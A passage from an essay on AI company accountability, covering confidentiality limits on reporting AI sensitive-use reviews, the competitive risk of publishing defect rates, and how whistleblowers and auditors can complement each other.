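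Companies also have to protect their customers' confidentiality. Many of Microsoft's sensitive-use cases are systems built for a particular customer, and even a short description of one could identify the customer. Publishing yearly totals of approvals, conditions and refusals would avoid this in most cases.

The hardest objection to answer is that honest reporting can hurt a company. A company that reports a 3% defect rate may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing, and a lawyer could quote the figure in court. One company can't solve this problem alone, but a rule requiring every competitor to publish the same measure could. Companies do respond to such rules. Microsoft, for example, published summaries of its training data before a California law on the subject took effect, although such a summary is much less embarrassing than a defect rate.

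### Whistleblowers

Auditors can only ask for records they know about, and employees often know of others. For example, much of the best evidence about Meta's chatbot reviews came from internal documents that reached journalists or a court.

Companies usually prefer employees to report problems internally. Over the past year Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to cover concerns about AI, and says it wants employees to feel confident using them. An internal channel can be fast, and the people who handle a complaint can examine confidential files without a legal dispute. But the complaint goes to the company that the employee is worried about. Outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company publishes what happened, and Microsoft's report doesn't include how many AI concerns employees raised or how many led to a change. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because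 zero complaints could mean that nothing was wrong or that employees were afraid to speak.

A regulator, court or journalist can act when the internal channel fails, but employees take a risk by going to one. Confidentiality agreements and legal advice kept many people from talking even to researchers like Ali and colleagues. Leaks also give a partial picture, because an employee may have seen only one side of a dispute or may have a grievance.

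Whistleblowers and auditors are most useful together. Suppose an auditor finds perfect records for 60 launches, and an employee then reports that managers picked those launches for the audit and told the red team to test them lightly. The employee's word doesn't prove this, but the auditor can ask for the full list of launches, draw a new sample and interview the testers without their managers present.
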